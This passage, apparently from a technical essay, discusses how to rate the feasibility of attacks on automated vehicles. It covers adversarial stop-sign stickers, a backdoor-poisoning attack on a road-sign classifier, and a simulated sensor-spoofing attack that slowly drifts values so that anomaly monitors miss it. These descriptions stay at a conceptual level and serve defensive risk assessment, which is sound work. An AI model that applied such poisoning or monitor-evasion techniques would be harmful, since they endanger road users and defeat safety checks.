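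Attack methods also become easier over time. Under ENISA's guide, certification bodies set a date after which evaluators no longer give points for inventing a known type of attack. An analyst today should likewise give no points for the idea of averaging a sticker over many views, which Eykholt and colleagues published in 2017, because the only work left is to apply it to a new target.

### Effort as several numbers

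Some researchers have tried to measure the effort an attack takes, which other analysts estimate by judgement. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, built a tool that runs an attack and records the effort required. They tested it on a classifier for German road signs, using poisoned training data rather than stickers. They corrupted half of the training images so that the model would learn to mislabel pictures with a hidden trigger. Accuracy fell from 94% to 6%.

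They describe the attacker's effort and the damage with four values: 21 steps, 1,037 seconds, the computing resources (9% of the processor and about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory), and a damage score of 4.62. They found no sound way to combine steps, seconds and memory into one value for effort, so they kept the three separate.

This is a fair objection to the automotive scale, which combines different kinds of effort by converting them to points. A month of work and specialised equipment both score 4 points, but nobody has shown that attackers find them equally hard to come by.

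The measurements are less useful. The 1,037 seconds include the computer's time to train the model and run the attack, but not the person's time, which a feasibility rating needs. The tool counts every step equally, from choosing a trigger to training a second model. The damage score is also hard to reproduce. Schröder and Breier say they inverted the four accuracy measures and added them up, but the values they print give 3.89. They then call the risk critical without having estimated the probability of an attack, although the mildest level in the classification they use depends on it.

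Analysts can sometimes compare attacks without combining the factors. In Breier and Hou's terms, one attack path dominates another if it can cause at least the same damage and is no harder on any factor. Knocking the sign over might score 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0, and the sticker 1, 6, 0, 1 and 0. The sticker can't be easier however the factors are weighted, so it can't raise the risk while the easier path is available. The critics' argument about simpler attacks therefore holds only when the simpler attack can cause at least the same damage, and it fails when, for example, the attacker wants to discredit one manufacturer.

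### A score built from published success rates

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, go in the opposite direction and combine everything into one score. The owner of a system fills in a questionnaire about a particular attacker's access and the harm that different failures would do. The program multiplies the answers relevant to an attack to get its feasibility $F$, takes the logarithm, and rescales the result so that it lies between 0 and 1 across all the attacks on its list:

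$$F' = \frac{\log F - \min}{\max - \min}$$

It then multiplies $F'$ by a success rate $R$ from published papers. It does this separately for digital and physical versions of the attack, combines the two, and multiplies by the impact $I$:

$$\text{risk} = 10 \cdot I \cdot \big[\,1 - (1 - F'_d R_d)(1 - F'_p R_p)\,\big]$$

with an upper limit of 10. The subscripts stand for digital and physical.

Suppose the sticker has no digital version, a physical feasibility of 0.8 and an impact of 1. Its risk is 5.1 with the 63.5% success rate that Eykholt and colleagues reported on YOLO v2 outdoors, and 1.5 with the 18.9% they reported on Faster R-CNN. Both rates were measured on models, but the formula uses them as the chance that a car will miss the sign.

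The success rates come from a language model's summaries of papers. Shapira and colleagues checked 50 of these records by hand and found an average accuracy score of 0.8. That may be good enough for a rough ranking, but it adds another source of error. Digital attacks succeeded more often than physical ones in every field in the collection that had both, which agrees with the tests on printed signs.

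The rescaling is a bigger problem for anyone who wants an absolute rating, because the easiest attack on the list always gets a feasibility of 1, even if every attack on that system is hard. The program can therefore rank the attacks on one system, but its scores can't show whether that system is harder to attack than another.

Shapira and colleagues also extend the method to defences by multiplying an attack's risk before the defence by its success rate after it. But the earlier risk already includes a success rate. If an attack works half the time both before and after, the defence has achieved nothing, yet the formula still halves the risk.

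They tested the program on six real systems, including an email malware detector and a model that ranks product reviews. The people who worked on each system said whether they agreed with the program's top five threats, and three experts rated its overall accuracy at an average of 9 out of 10. But the experts saw the program's ranking before forming their own, and they reached their verdicts together, so their answers show only that they found the ranking plausible. A better test would have asked each expert to rank the threats independently first.

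The method uses "likelihood" to mean the chance that an attack would succeed if the chosen attacker tried it. The formula does not include whether anyone has tried the attack, so it has the same gap as the automotive scale.

### Thirteen points in a simulated car

White-box papers can also make an attack look harder than it is. Mairaj ud din and Ahmed simulated an attacker on a car's internal network, between a sensor and the lane-keeping controller, who changes one value, the car's distance from the centre of the lane. To avoid detection, the attacker sends the value the monitors expect plus a small error that grows slowly. The controller corrects for a deviation that doesn't exist and steers the car out of its lane.

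They compared two ways to predict the expected value. One uses the maker's design data, including the car's dynamics and the settings of its monitoring software. The other uses only a recording of normal traffic, to which the attacker fits a standard statistical model. Both pushed the car about 1.25 metres off course, more than the 0.9 metres to the edge of the lane. None of the seven monitors, five of which used machine learning, raised an alarm on more than 2.4% of samples. The scores were very different:

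| Factor | With design data | With recorded traffic only |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the item | 7 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 21 | 8 |
| Feasibility | Low | High |

Dropping the need for design data removed 13 points and raised the feasibility rating by two bands. Only 7 of those points were for the knowledge itself, and removing them alone would have brought the sum to 14 and the rating to medium. The other 6 were for time and expertise, because fitting a standard model takes less of both.

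An analyst who had read only papers that assume design data would have rated this attack too low. The stop sign attack could be underrated in the same way. If the analyst counts the car's secret detector as confidential knowledge because the best-known attack is white-box, the score rises from 8 to 15 and the feasibility rating falls to medium. But an attacker may not need to know the detector if they can test patterns on a rented car or use tape. A paper's assumptions show what was enough for the researchers, which may be more than an attacker needs.

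The rating of 8 is uncertain. The test simulated a 380-kilogram vehicle at 20 km/h, and the score allows at most a week for the whole attack. On a production car, the attacker would first have to get between the sensor and the controller. If that took an expert up to a month, the sum would be 14 and the feasibility would be medium.

Mairaj ud din and Ahmed also propose a way to include detection without changing the effort score. One of the standard's example formulas calculates risk as $1 + I \cdot F$, where both impact $I$ and feasibility $F$ go up to 2. They add a third factor:

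$$R_{\text{det}} = 1 + I \cdot F \cdot E$$

$E$ is the share of attacked samples that the best monitor fails to flag. The attack based on recorded traffic keeps a risk of 4.91, while the risk of one that replays old messages falls from 5 to 1.83 because the best monitor flags 79% of its samples.

Keeping the measurement separate is a good idea because the analyst can update it whenever the monitors change. But a share of samples is as hard to interpret as a share of video frames. A monitor that flags 79% of samples would probably raise an alarm almost at once, so the replay attack may have much less than a 21% chance of escaping notice. Even an early alarm helps only if the car or driver can act on it. For the stop sign, the useful figure would be how often a map or another sensor reveals the missing sign in time to brake.

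### How far analysts may disagree

The worked example illustrates how easily two competent analysts can reach different ratings. If each chooses between the lower and higher scores for time, opportunity and equipment, there are eight possible combinations, of which four sum to 12 or less and four to 14 or more. Two analysts choosing at random and independently would disagree on the rating half the time, without either making an obvious mistake.

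Breier and Hou found a larger range for a single hardware attack, which uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a security check. The sum is 11, 15, 21 or 27, one in each of the four bands, depending on who the attacker is and whether the method is already known.

People who use the standard have complained about this. Greiner, Massierer and colleagues (2022) base their criticism in *A supplier’s perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* on a car-parts supplier's first months with the standard, and suggest more specific interpretations and additional examples. Oberti and colleagues say the fixed point values can produce misleading results because analysts can't adapt them to vehicle networks.

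These criticisms are plausible, but they rest mostly on experience and argument. The obvious test is to have several teams rate the same attack and compare their scores. Breier and Hou haven't done this for their own method, but they list it as future work. Until someone does, it's hard to say whether teams' scores typically differ by two points or by ten.

The proposed remedies address different causes. Detailed definitions, like ENISA's price limits for equipment, help when analysts interpret the levels differently. In *WOLVES*, Kamtam, Lu and colleagues estimate the window of opportunity by simulation, which could help when analysts lack data. Letting each company adjust the points, as Oberti and colleagues' criticism suggests, might suit vehicles better but would make different companies' ratings harder to compare.

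Smart-card evaluation also has a procedure for disputes. The evaluator must justify every score in writing, the developer can challenge it, and the certification body decides if they can't agree. The written justification records why the evaluator chose the score, though the score may still be wrong. If an analyst rating the sticker writes "equipment 4, because the attacker needs the car", the next analyst can object that the attacker can rent one.

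### Evidence that should change a rating

Evidence about effort should change the feasibility rating, and evidence about behaviour should change the likelihood entry:

| New evidence | Feasibility of the sticker attack | Separate likelihood entry |
|---|---|---|
| Someone releases code or a pattern ready to print | Raise it if the pattern works on the car, since time and expertise fall | Note that more people could now try |
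| Researchers hide a sign from this model with its current software | Rate a follower who copies them | No direct change |
| A few published patterns fail on the car | Little or no change | No change |
| The supplier describes a defence but provides no test results | No change | No change |
| Testers who know the defence report how long they tried and what they used | Lower it as far as the results support | No change |
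| Criminals use the sticker | Change it only if the case reveals an easier method | Raise it |
| Nobody records an attack | No change | Lower it only if someone would probably have noticed |
| A software update changes the detector | Repeat the tests | No change |

Breier and Hou are equally strict about suppliers' descriptions. They give no credit for a description, because it shows that a protection exists but not how strong it is. They accept a summary of an evaluation in some cases. But if the impact is at least major and the attack could spread beyond one vehicle or defeat a central safeguard, they require test results from hardware and software representative of the production version. Their method covers attacks on control units, and they say attacks on sensors need their own interpretation. But a sticker that works on every car of one model also affects more than one vehicle, so it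 seems reasonable to require tests of the real product for that attack too.

A company that rates feasibility from publications alone will often overrate attacks that fail on its product, and may spend money on a more robust detector that it doesn't need. It can also underrate an attack, such as McAfee's tape, if it scores the effort of the original research rather than the effort of repeating the attack.

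Field tests correct many of these errors, but they can create false confidence. A car that resists six old patterns may fail against a seventh, and a result for one software version may not apply to the next. The company may also test only the attacks it has read about. False confidence is the more dangerous error, because a company that lowers its rating may stop looking for a problem that still exists.

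If the company keeps likelihood separate, it avoids mistaking a lack of interest for a lack of ability. It may still put off fixing an easy attack until someone gets hurt, because nobody has used it yet. It may also keep treating the sticker as an easy attack if the effort score stays at 8 after thorough tests have shown that the attack is much harder on its own car. It can avoid this second error by correcting the effort score with field tests while still recording likelihood separately.
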